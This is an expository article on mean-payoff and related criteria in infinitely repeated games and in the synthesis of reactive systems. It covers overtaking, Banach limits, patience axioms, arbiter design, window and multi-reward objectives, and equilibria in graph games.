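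If the agreed payoff equals a player's minmax payoff, no punishment of fixed length can cancel the gain from a departure, because the offender still earns the agreed amount while the others punish. A player who kept departing could then raise their average permanently. In Sorin's proof, the others respond to a departure at step *n* by punishing until the offender's average is within 1/*n* of the agreed payoff. Later departures bring longer punishments, so the gain in the average tends to 0.

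### Punishing those who fail to punish

Rubinstein (1979), in *Equilibrium in Supergames with the Overtaking Criterion*, objected that the limit of means ignores any finite stretch of time. He studied players who instead use the overtaking criterion, under which one payoff stream is better than another if its running total eventually stays ahead by some fixed amount. Colin's ten steps of punishment matter under this criterion, because if he accepted the even division during those steps, his total would stay 100 higher than if he punished. He would therefore not punish, and Rowena could safely be greedy.

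Rubinstein's solution is to punish the person who fails to punish. If Colin skips a punishment, Rowena divides greedily for a while, which leaves him 1 per step instead of 10. Twelve greedy steps are enough to deter him from skipping a ten-step punishment. If he skips it, he gets 10 in the first step and 1 in each of the next 12, for a total of 22 after 13 steps. If he punishes her, he gets nothing for ten steps and 10 in each of the next three, for a total of 30. Eleven greedy steps are too few, because after 12 steps he has 21 if he skips the punishment and 20 if he carries it out.

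Rubinstein gives a general rule for the length of the punishment. We multiply the number of punishing steps the player still owed by the most the player could gain per step by disobeying, divide by the player's loss per step when punished, round down and add 1. For Colin, 10 × 10/9 is about 11.1, which gives 12. Rowena earns 100 per step while she punishes Colin, so she needs no further threat. In other games, people who punish a non-punisher may also have to fear punishment, and so on. Aumann compares this with a driver who doesn't bribe a policeman and a policeman who refuses bribes, each for fear of being reported.

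Rubinstein proved that any single outcome of the stage game that gives every player strictly more than their minmax payoff can be repeated forever in a subgame-perfect equilibrium under the overtaking criterion. If a player gets exactly their minmax payoff and could gain by deviating, repeating the outcome is not even a Nash equilibrium, because no punishment can cancel the gain.

Punishments can get longer at each stage of this process. Longer punishments work under the overtaking criterion, but a discounting player gives a punishment of any length at most the weight of 1/(1 − β) undiscounted steps. In 1986, Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin addressed this by rewarding players who punish, instead of only threatening those who don't. Their theorem requires feasible payoffs varied enough to reward a punisher without also rewarding the offender.

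They gave an example in which three players each choose one of two options and all get 1 if their choices agree and 0 otherwise. Each player's minmax payoff is 0. However the players randomise, at least two of them choose the same option with probability at least 1/2, so the third can get at least 1/4 by choosing it too. If *w* is the worst subgame-perfect equilibrium payoff with discount factor β, then *w* ≥ (1 − β)/4 + β*w*, so *w* is at least 1/4 for every β below 1. But with average payoffs, 0 for everyone is a subgame-perfect equilibrium payoff.

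Overtaking can produce odd results when chance is involved. In another of Rubinstein's examples, player 1 can either take a sure 1 or play a matching game that pays 2 or 0 with equal probability. Suppose player 1 plays the matching game until the total is 1 more than the number of steps, then takes the sure 1 forever. This moment arrives with probability 1, and the total then stays 1 above the expected total from playing the matching game forever. The plan is therefore almost certain to beat the matching game if we compare its actual total with that expected total, even though the long-run average payoff is the same.

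### When both players are scored by the limsup

Suppose two players share a reward of 1 at each step and take turns receiving all of it, in blocks whose lengths double. If mean payoff is defined by the limsup, each player gets 2/3, so their payoffs add up to 4/3 although they share only 1 per step. If the blocks instead have lengths 1, 2, 6, 24, and so on, each player gets a mean payoff of 1, the same as receiving the whole reward at every step. An even split gives each player only 1/2, so players who cared only about the limsup would prefer the growing blocks.

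The two players' scores come from different times, because one player's average is highest when the other's is lowest, and no feasible pair of payoffs matches them. This doesn't happen in a zero-sum game, because scoring one player by the limsup means scoring the other by the liminf.

Economists commonly use the liminf, which gives each player 1/3 with doubling blocks and 0 with factorial ones. The two players' scores then never add up to more than 1, and neither player gains by making the averages swing. But with doubling blocks, the liminf undercounts the reward, leaving a third of it out of both scores.

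Sorin instead requires the expected running averages to converge in equilibrium, which rules out growing blocks as an agreed plan. A player might still make the averages swing by departing from the plan, so Sorin distinguishes lower and upper equilibria. In a lower equilibrium, no player can raise the liminf of their expected averages above the agreed payoff by departing, and in an upper equilibrium, no player can raise even the limsup above it. The stricter *uniform* equilibrium requires that, for every ε > 0, no departure gains more than ε per step in any sufficiently long finite game.

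A *Banach limit* avoids the problem differently. It assigns a number to every bounded sequence, including those that don't converge, and has these properties:

- It is linear, so the number assigned to a sum of two sequences is the sum of their numbers.
- It is never negative for a sequence without negative terms, and it is 1 for the constant sequence 1, 1, 1, ....
- It does not change when the first term is removed.

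These properties imply that a Banach limit equals the ordinary limit when that limit exists. *Strong and safe Nash equilibrium in some repeated 3-player games* (2017) applies Banach limits to the running averages of the players' payoffs. By linearity, the scores of the two players who share a reward then always add up to 1. The disadvantage is that different Banach limits can give different scores. With doubling blocks, one gives player 1 a score of 2/3 and player 2 a score of 1/3, another gives the reverse, and others give every split in between. Proofs that Banach limits exist rely on the axiom of choice or a similar principle, so nobody can write one down explicitly.

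### Axioms for patience

Marinacci (1998), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Complete Patience and Time Invariance*, asked which preferences justify these rules. He started from a player who likes to smooth payoffs, in the sense that a mixture of two equally good streams is at least as good as either. He then added *time invariance*, which roughly means that the payoffs in any finite number of steps do not matter. If nothing else restricts the preferences, the player scores a stream by its worst average over long windows:

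lim inf_j (x_{j+1} + ... + x_{j+T})/T as T → ∞,

where inf_j is the lowest value over all starting points *j*. This is also the lowest number that any Banach limit assigns to the stream.

Complete patience is harder to define. In a finite sequence, a patient player shouldn't care about the order of the payoffs. But if we allow every reordering of an infinite sequence, we can turn a stream that pays 1 at every second step into one that pays 1 at every fourth step. A player who doesn't care about order must value both equally, and Marinacci showed that such a player looks only at the liminf of single payoffs. He therefore allowed only reorderings that preserve the long-run frequency of each payoff level. Indifference to these reorderings, together with time invariance and a technical condition, leads to what he called the Polya Index. To calculate it, we take the average over the last fraction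 ε of the play so far, find its liminf as the play goes on, and let ε tend to 0.

| Stream | Worst long window | Polya Index | Liminf of averages | Limsup of averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0, ... | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Ones, except for *k* zeros starting at step 10ᵏ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Doubling blocks | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The Polya Index equals the long-run average whenever that average exists, so Marinacci's axioms also justify the ordinary average for streams that have one. The doubling-block stream scores 0 because, at the end of a block of zeros, the second half of the play so far is all zeros. Marinacci also expressed the liminf of the averages as the lowest score under a smaller set of weightings, but he could not find an axiom that singles out this set.

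Later work characterises the average with fewer assumptions. Pivato's *A Characterization of Cesàro Average Utility* (2020) identifies the preferences that rank streams by the limit of their average utility. Li and Wakker's *A simple and general axiomatization of average utility maximization for infinite streams* (2024) requires only that the set of streams include all periodic ones.

A ranking that places 1, 0, 1, 0, ... and 0, 1, 0, 1, ... equally cannot satisfy both stationarity and Strong Pareto, another plausible principle. Stationarity means that adding the same payoff to the front of two streams doesn't change their ranking. Strong Pareto means that a stream is better if it pays at least as much at every step and more at one of them. By stationarity, adding 0 to the front of both streams leaves them equal, so 0, 1, 0, 1, ... ranks equally with 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, .... Then 1, 0, 1, 0, 1,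 ... also ranks equally with 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, .... This violates Strong Pareto, because these two streams differ only in the first step, where the first pays more. *The limit of discounted utilitarianism* (2018) discusses this conflict. The mean payoff satisfies stationarity and violates Strong Pareto. *Impartial utilitarianism on infinite utility streams* (2025) avoids such conflicts by slightly weakening the Pareto principle, and extends its axioms from streams with a long-run average to all bounded streams.

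### Very long games of unknown length

Few people are indifferent to everything that happens in the next thousand years, so the average is hard to defend as a literal description of preferences. Sorin justifies the infinite game as an approximation to a long game whose length the players don't know. Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma respond to any defection by defecting forever, and the game lasts *T* rounds. A player's best deviation is to defect only in the last round, which gains 1 in total, or 1/*T* per round (0.01 for 100 rounds). The same strategies are therefore nearly optimal in every long game, and the players can use them without knowing *T*.

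This defence assumes that players ignore small gains. If they know *T* exactly and pursue every gain, they defect from the start. They can cooperate without ignoring small gains if they are uncertain in the right way about when the game ends. The discount factor β can represent the probability that the game continues after each step. Permanent retaliation then sustains cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma once β reaches 1/3, when the game lasts only 1.5 steps on average. Rowena and Colin need a probability of 0.9, or 10 steps on average.

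Because the mean payoff ignores any finite number of steps, it also changes the value of private information. Suppose a fair coin selects one of two zero-sum games, and only player 1 learns which. In the first game, player 1 gets 1 if player 1 chooses top and player 2 chooses left. In the second, player 1 gets 1 for bottom and right. All other payoffs are 0. If they play once, player 1 chooses top in the first game and bottom in the second, and expects 1/2. If they play the selected game forever, these choices reveal it after one step, and player 2 can then hold player 1 to 0. Player 1 does better by ignoring the information and choosing top or bottom with equal probability at every step, which secures an expected mean payoff of 1/4.

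If the first game has probability *p*, this strategy secures u(p) = p(1 − p), the value of the game in which neither player knows which game it is. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) proves that, for every payoff function unaffected by changes to finitely many steps, the most player 1 can guarantee is cav u, the smallest concave function that is at least *u* everywhere. In the example, *u* is already concave, so cav u = u. The result covers both the limsup and the liminf of the averages, but not discounted payoffs. Under some of these payoff functions, player 2 may be unable to hold player 1 to this amount, and the game then has no value.

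### Too many equilibria

Benoît and Krishna (1996) describe the set of equilibrium outcomes in folk theorems as "essentially unrestricted". In the prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium payoffs include (1, 1) from permanent defection, (3, 3) from full cooperation, and (11/3, 1). In the last case, player 2 always cooperates while player 1 defects two times out of three, so player 2 earns no more than by defecting forever. *Repeated Games*, a set of lecture notes, asks whether game theory then loses "all predictive power". The folk theorem rules out payoffs below the minmax level but doesn't predict which of the remaining agreements people will reach.

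The same difficulty arises with discounting, since with two players the equilibrium payoffs of the discounted game approach the same set as β tends to 1. Requiring subgame perfection doesn't reduce the set of equilibrium payoffs under the limit of means. Under overtaking, Rubinstein showed that among single outcomes repeated forever, this requirement excludes only some of those in which a player gets exactly the minmax payoff.

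Aumann proved a sharper result in 1959 by allowing groups of players to deviate together. In a *strong* equilibrium, no group can change its strategies so that all its members gain. The strong equilibrium payoffs of the repeated game are those of the *core*, the set of outcomes that no group can improve for all its members. In the prisoner's dilemma this excludes (1, 1), because both players would rather cooperate. It leaves every point on the two edges of the quadrilateral that run from (1, 11/3) through (3, 3) to (11/3, 1), so the players still have to choose among these points.

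Another restriction requires the same strategies to form an equilibrium for every discount factor close enough to 1, which extends Blackwell optimality to several players. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) finds that, when players see all past moves, this still allows a large set of payoffs, though smaller than under the usual criterion. The requirement makes it hard to get players to randomise, because a player randomises only between equally good moves, and moves that are equally good for one discount factor may not be for another. When players see only imperfect signals of past moves, randomisation matters more, and the requirement rules out relatively more payoffs.

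## Specifying and building reactive systems in computer science

Computer scientists mostly use the mean payoff to specify how a reactive system, such as an operating system or a lift controller, should behave, whereas economists use it to model how patient people behave. A reactive system has no final output to check, so its specification has to describe infinite runs.

In *synthesis*, a computer builds the system from the specification by solving a game between the system and its environment. At each step the environment chooses the inputs, and the system then chooses the outputs. The system wins if the play satisfies the specification. A winning strategy with finite memory is a working design because it describes a finite-state machine that reads inputs and produces outputs.

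### Correct but unwanted systems

An *arbiter* controls access to a shared resource, such as a printer, by answering clients' requests with grants. A natural specification requires the arbiter to grant every request eventually and never to give two grants at once. In *Better Quality in Synthesis through Quantitative Objectives*, Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues (2009) point out that this specification allows some poor arbiters, such as one that grants access to each client in turn whether or not anybody has asked, or one that makes every client wait for a million steps.

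The designer could add more rules, for instance that no client receives a second grant before making a new request. But such rules are easy to forget and hard to get right, and there may be no system that satisfies them all. A fixed deadline for grants depends on the number of clients and on how long a step takes. Bloem and colleagues therefore keep the yes-or-no specification short and add a score that ranks the systems satisfying it.

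A system's score comes from a *quantitative language*, a function that assigns a value to every infinite sequence of letters, where each letter lists the requests and grants of one step. An ordinary specification is the special case with only two values, 1 for acceptable sequences and 0 for all others. A *mean-payoff automaton* is a finite-state machine that defines a quantitative language. It reads the sequence letter by letter, collects a reward on each transition, and assigns the sequence the liminf of the running averages of these rewards. The system's score is the lowest value, over all inputs, of the sequences it produces.

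Suppose an arbiter has one client and must grant each request in the same step or the next. The table compares three correct arbiters under two ways of giving rewards.

| Arbiter | 1 for each step without a grant | 1 for each step without an unnecessary grant |
|---|---|---|
| Grants at every step | 0 | 0 |
| Grants each request at once | 0 | 1 |
| Waits one step if it can | 1/2 | 1 |

In the middle column, the worst input is a request at every step. The waiting arbiter then grants at every second step, and each grant answers two requests. In the last column, the worst input is no requests at all, so every grant by the first arbiter is unnecessary. If we add the two rewards, the scores are 0, 1 and 3/2, and the waiting arbiter has the highest.

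To find the best arbiter for the middle column, we can solve a mean-payoff game whose state records whether a request is pending from the previous step. If one is pending, the arbiter must grant it now and earns 0. If none is pending, the environment sends a new request, which the arbiter can either grant immediately for 0 or delay for a reward of 1, in which case it must grant in the next step. Waiting whenever it can earns the arbiter an average of 1/2. This is the value of the game, so no correct arbiter scores higher.

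The automaton can also enforce the deadline. Bloem and colleagues raise the reward of every permitted step by 1 and give 0 forever after a missed deadline. Every correct arbiter then scores at least 1, and any arbiter that can miss a deadline scores 0.

Checking an existing system is easier than building one. Running the system and the automaton side by side gives a finite graph whose vertices are pairs of states. The system's score is the lowest average weight of a reachable cycle, which Karp's formula computes.

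With two clients, the designer may want quick answers for client 1 and, among systems equally good for client 1, quick answers for client 2. Suppose both clients send a request at every second step. Serving client 1 immediately and client 2 one step later gives the averages (1, 1/2), and the opposite order gives (1/2, 1). Bloem and colleagues compare such pairs in dictionary order, so (1, 1/2) ranks higher. They combine the two rewards into one by multiplying the first by n²R + 1 and adding the second, where *n* is the number of vertices and *R* the largest second reward. With 10 vertices and second rewards of up to 5, the factor is 501. Two different cycle averages of the first reward differ by at least 1/n², so after the multiplication this difference outweighs any difference in the second reward. Since the game now has a single reward, both players still have optimal positional strategies.

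These scores are calculated for the worst possible input. If the designer knows how likely the inputs are, an expected score may be more useful. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) mentions such methods, and notes that quantitative synthesis finds better solutions but does not directly determine which assumptions to make about the environment.

### A duty done ever more rarely

A missed deadline can be detected after finitely many steps, but no finite run violates the rule that the arbiter *eventually* grants every request. Computer scientists express such rules with the parity condition, which depends on what happens infinitely often.

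Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jurdziński (2005), in *Mean-Payoff Parity Games*, combined mean-payoff and parity objectives. The player receives the liminf mean payoff if the play satisfies the parity condition, and −∞ otherwise. In their example, a single player moves between a hub and two neighbouring vertices, returning to the hub after every visit. The hub and one neighbour each have reward 10. The other neighbour has reward 2, but the player must visit it infinitely often to satisfy the parity condition.

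A positional strategy has to go to the low-payoff vertex every time, which gives an average of 6. If the player makes *k* trips to the good neighbour for each trip to the low-payoff vertex, the average is 10 − 4/(k + 1), which is 8 for k = 1 and 9.96 for k = 99. The player reaches 10 in the limit by making one good trip before the first low-payoff trip, two before the second, three before the third, and so on, since the average after *m* such rounds is 10 − 8/(m + 3).

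No finite-memory strategy achieves a mean payoff of 10. With *M* memory values, the play eventually repeats a cycle of at most 3*M* steps. This cycle must include the low-payoff vertex, so its average is at most 10 − 8/(3*M*).

In the general solution, an optimal player likewise spends a long time maximising the average, then takes finitely many steps to satisfy the parity condition, and lengthens the first phase each round. Capping the length of that phase gives a finite-memory strategy, and Bloem and colleagues show that a large enough cap brings the result as close to the value as desired. They also prove that if some finite-memory strategy is optimal, then so is some positional one, so a player who needs memory to play optimally needs an infinite amount. The opponent always has an optimal positional strategy.

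Getting close to the value can also take a lot of memory. Najib (2026), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees*, considers a player with two states, with payoffs 0 and 1, who must visit the payoff-0 state infinitely often. To average at least 1 − 1/b, the player needs at least b/2 memory values. A target of 0.999999 therefore takes at least 500,000 memory values, although the target itself is short to write down.

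Suppose an arbiter must eventually grant every request and earns 1 for each step without a grant. Granting at every *k*-th step scores 1 − 1/*k* on average, so there is always a better finite machine. An arbiter with infinite memory can score 1 by granting only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16, and so on, but its clients wait longer and longer. Bloem and colleagues conclude that "as rarely as possible" combines badly with "eventually". If the arbiter is instead rewarded for quick grants or penalised only for unnecessary ones, a finite machine is optimal.

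### Good averages within a bounded time

The arbiter with ever rarer grants shows a general weakness of the mean payoff, which allows longer and longer bad stretches as long as each is short compared with the play before it. Krishnendu Chatterjee, Laurent Doyen, Mickael Randour and Jean-François Raskin proposed a remedy in *Looking at mean-payoff and total-payoff through windows*. The designer chooses a target *t* and a maximum window length *L*. For every step of the play, the average payoff counted from that step must reach *t* within *L* steps.

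A play that meets this condition consists of consecutive pieces of at most *L* steps, each with an average of at least *t*, so its liminf mean payoff is at least *t*. The converse is false, as the stream 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, ... shows for *t* = 1/2. Its running averages tend to 1/2, but from the start of a block of *k* zeros it takes 2*k* steps to reach an average of 1/2, so every *L* fails once *k* is large enough. The stream 1, 0, 1, 0, ... has the same mean payoff and needs only *L* = 2.

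In the game with the hub, a target of 9 requires a window of at least eight steps, because the average from the expensive vertex is (10j − 8)/j after *j* steps if the play does not return there. A target of 10 is impossible because a window that opens at the expensive vertex never reaches that average, although an infinite-memory strategy has mean payoff 10.

A system needs only finite memory to meet a window objective with a fixed *L*, because it just has to remember the age and total payoff of the oldest window that has not yet reached the target. When that window reaches the target, every later window has reached it too. The oldest window's average was below the target until then, so the steps since any later starting point must average above the target.

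In a mean-payoff game with value *v*, an optimal positional strategy also guarantees any target average *t* below *v* within a bounded window of steps. The strategy collects at least v·j − 2(n − 1)W in any *j* steps, where *n* is the number of vertices and *W* is the largest absolute weight, so the average reaches *t* within 2(n − 1)W/(v − t) steps. For the three-vertex game with value 1, a target of 1/2 needs at most 40 steps.

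If the target equals the value, there may be no suitable window. Suppose Max's only edge has weight −1 and leads to a vertex controlled by Min, who can either take a loop of weight 0 or move back along an edge of weight +1. The value is 0, but Min can loop for longer on each visit, so Max cannot guarantee that the total recovers within any fixed time.

### Several rewards at once

Designers often care about several quantities, such as response time and power use. *The Complexity of Multi-Mean-Payoff and Multi-Energy Games* (Velner, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2012) studies games in which each edge carries a list of weights and the player has to meet a target for the average of each. All the targets are equally binding, whereas a dictionary order ranks the rewards by priority.

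The main example has one player and two states. A loop at the first state has payoff (2, 0), a loop at the second has payoff (0, 2), and moving between them has payoff (0, 0).

- With finite memory, the play ends in a repeating cycle. If the cycle uses both loops, it also contains crossings, which pay nothing, so the two averages add up to less than 2. Taking each loop nine times per cycle gives (0.9, 0.9). The player can come close to (1, 1) but never reach it.
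- With infinite memory and the liminf, the player takes each loop once, then each twice, then each three times, and so on. After *m* rounds both averages are (m + 1)/(m + 3), and the current round is too short to disturb them much. Both tend to 1.
- With infinite memory and the limsup, the player stays at each loop until the average of its reward is close to 2, and gets closer on every visit. Both rewards have a limsup of 2, although the player never earns more than 2 per step in total.

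Finite memory can therefore approach, but not reach, the scores that infinite memory achieves under the liminf, while infinite memory doubles both scores under the limsup.

The two versions also differ in how hard it is to decide whether the player can meet the targets. The limsup version reduces to games with one reward. We delete every vertex from which the opponent can keep one of the averages below its target, along with every vertex from which the opponent can force the play to such a vertex. We repeat this on the remaining graph until there is nothing more to delete. From each remaining vertex, the player can meet each target separately, and can meet all of them by working on one average after another, each time until it is close enough to its target. With *n* vertices and *k* rewards, this requires solving about *n*·*k* games with one reward.

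Under the liminf, the player cannot do this, because the other averages must not fall while the player raises one. Velner and colleagues prove that the problem is then coNP-complete. Their reduction starts from a logical formula made of clauses such as "x or not-y or z". In every round, the system names a clause and the environment picks one of its three parts. Each variable and each negated variable has its own reward. The reward for the environment's pick rises by 1, and the reward for its opposite falls by 1. The system must keep every average at 0 or above.

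If some assignment of true and false makes every clause true, the environment can always pick parts that are true under it. It then never picks both x and not-x, so the opposites of its picks only lose value, and at least one average has a liminf below 0. If there is no such assignment, an environment that answers each clause in a fixed way must, for some variable x, pick x for one clause and not-x for another. The system can then alternate between these two clauses, so that every average tends to 0. Using memory would not help the environment, because it never needs memory to win games of this kind. Deciding whether the system wins is therefore as hard as deciding whether a formula has no satisfying assignment.

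The same construction does not work for the limsup. If the environment picks x for one clause and y for another, the system can alternate between naming the two clauses, in blocks that grow rapidly. Once a block is long enough, picks from the other clause are rare, and the average they lower is close to 0 again.

### What the algorithms of 2026 change

Lu and colleagues found a polynomial-time algorithm for games with one reward and no randomness, so every problem that reduces efficiently to such games can also be solved in polynomial time.

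| Objective | Earlier classification | With the new algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Several rewards in dictionary order | in NP and coNP | polynomial |
| Several rewards, limsup | in NP and coNP | polynomial |
| Mean payoff and parity | in NP and coNP | polynomial for any fixed number of priorities |
| Several rewards, liminf | coNP-complete | unchanged |
| Several rewards, finite memory | coNP-complete | unchanged |
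| Several rewards, positional strategies for the system | NP-complete | unchanged |

For the dictionary order, the multiplication adds only polynomially many digits to the weights. Velner and colleagues had already noted that a polynomial-time algorithm for one reward would give one for the limsup version. The last three problems are complete for their classes, so a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them would imply that P equals NP.

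The recursive algorithm of Chatterjee and colleagues extends the new algorithm to games that combine mean payoff and parity. With *n* vertices and *d* priorities, it solves about nᵈ ordinary mean-payoff games and as many parity games, both of which can now be solved in polynomial time. The running time no longer depends on the size of the weights, but it is still exponential in *d*. *A pseudo-quasi-polynomial algorithm for mean-payoff parity games* (2018) replaced the exponential factor with a quasipolynomial one, but its running time grows with the size of the weights. Neither result gives a polynomial algorithm for an unlimited number of priorities.

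### Temporal logic with guarantees

Engineers usually write specifications in a temporal logic, whose formulas use words such as "always" and "eventually". Formulas of *alternating-time temporal logic* can also express that a group of players has a strategy that enforces a property whatever the other players do. Najib's paper adds targets for liminf mean payoffs to these statements.

A single strategy must meet both the temporal condition and the mean-payoff targets, and Najib shows that checking them separately isn't enough. Suppose a robot chooses once between a safe state with payoff 0 forever and an unsafe state with payoff 1 forever. It can stay safe or average 1, but no strategy does both.

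In a larger example, two robots carry pallets from two loading bays, each of which supplies its own production line. Both robots must choose the same bay, and they must serve both bays infinitely often. Each delivery adds 4 to its line's total. Other traffic can block the aisle once before each delivery, which subtracts 1 from both totals. If the robots alternate between the bays and the aisle is blocked before every delivery, each line gains 4 − 2 = 2 every six steps, an average of 1/3 per step. No strategy guarantees both lines a higher average, because when the aisle is blocked before every delivery, each delivery takes at least three steps and adds at most 4 − 2 = 2 to the two totals combined, so the two averages sum to at most 2/3. The robots need one bit of memory to record which bay they served last.

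Najib proves that checking such formulas against a given model, with a target for one reward, is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the running time can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the input. The logic without payoffs has the same complexity. Most of the time goes into translating the temporal formula into an automaton, so faster algorithms for mean-payoff games do not lower this bound.

Simpler formulas lead to games with few priorities. If each claim about a strategy contains a single temporal operator, the games have at most two priorities. If each claim has the form "if these events keep happening, then those events keep happening", which is common in synthesis, three priorities are enough. In August 2026, Najib gave pseudopolynomial bounds for checking these formulas with one reward. The algorithm of Lu and colleagues solves the resulting games in polynomial time.

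With several rewards, checking stays 2EXPTIME-complete if the players have finite memory. For unrestricted memory, Najib leaves open whether games that combine several mean payoffs with a parity condition are decidable. The usual method fixes a finite-memory strategy and examines the cycles of the finite graph that remains, but an infinite-memory strategy leaves no finite graph. Yaron Velner proved that games with arbitrary Boolean combinations of mean-payoff targets are undecidable, but his proof does not apply here because Najib's logic permits only lists of lower bounds.

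### Several players with their own goals

When several independent programs share a system, each has its own reward, and the question is which plays are stable. One form of stability is subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which no player can gain by deviating after any history. Repeated games with average payoffs have many such equilibria, but a mean-payoff game on a graph may have none.

For example, player 1 owns vertex *a* and player 2 owns vertex *b*. They move the token back and forth between the two vertices until one player takes an exit.

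| Outcome | Player 1 earns per step | Player 2 earns per step |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 exits | 1 | 2 |
| Player 2 exits | 0 | 1 |
| Nobody ever exits | 2 | 0 |

If player 1 plans to exit at infinitely many of the future visits to *a*, player 2 earns 2 by waiting and never exits, so player 1 would do better never to exit either. If player 1 instead plans never to exit after a certain point, player 2 does best to exit from then on, which leaves player 1 with 0, so player 1 would rather exit first. Every plan for player 1 falls into one of these two cases, so none is stable.

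A *weak* subgame-perfect equilibrium requires only that no player can gain by deviating finitely many times and then returning to the plan. The game has such an equilibrium, in which player 1 always plans to exit and player 2 always waits. Player 1 gains nothing by postponing the exit a hundred times, because the long-run average is still 1.

*The Weak Negotiation Function* describes both kinds of equilibrium with labels on the vertices. Each label is the lowest payoff that the vertex's owner would accept there, and one player's demands can justify raising another's:

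1. Each player can secure 1 by exiting, so both labels start at 1.
2. Player 1 can earn 1 only by exiting at some point, unless nobody ever exits, which player 2 would not accept. Player 2 can therefore count on earning 2 by waiting, and the label at *b* rises to 2.
3. Player 2 will now never exit. Player 1 can go back and forth forever and earn 2, so the label at *a* also rises to 2.
4. No play gives both players 2, so there is no subgame-perfect equilibrium.

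Step 3 does not happen for weak equilibria, because their calculation allows a player only one departure from the plan, followed by a play that satisfies every label. The labels stay at 1 and 2, and every play in which player 1 eventually exits satisfies them.

The paper gives a new and much shorter proof that every mean-payoff game on a finite graph has a weak subgame-perfect equilibrium. It also shows that deciding whether a game has one with payoffs in given ranges is NP-complete, as it is for ordinary subgame-perfect equilibria. The proof shows that the final labels have polynomially many digits, so an algorithm can guess and check them in polynomial time. Since the problem is NP-complete, the new algorithms for two-player games do not make it polynomial.

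Randomised strategies bring the two-vertex game close to an ordinary subgame-perfect equilibrium. Player 1 always exits, and player 2 exits with probability 0.001 at each visit to *b*. If player 1 never exits, player 2 eventually will, which leaves player 1 with 0. Player 2 loses at most 0.001 by sometimes exiting when waiting would have given a payoff of 2. János Flesch, Jeroen Kuipers, Gijs Schoenmakers and Koos Vrieze asked whether every mean-payoff game has a randomised equilibrium of this kind for every positive error. The question is still open.
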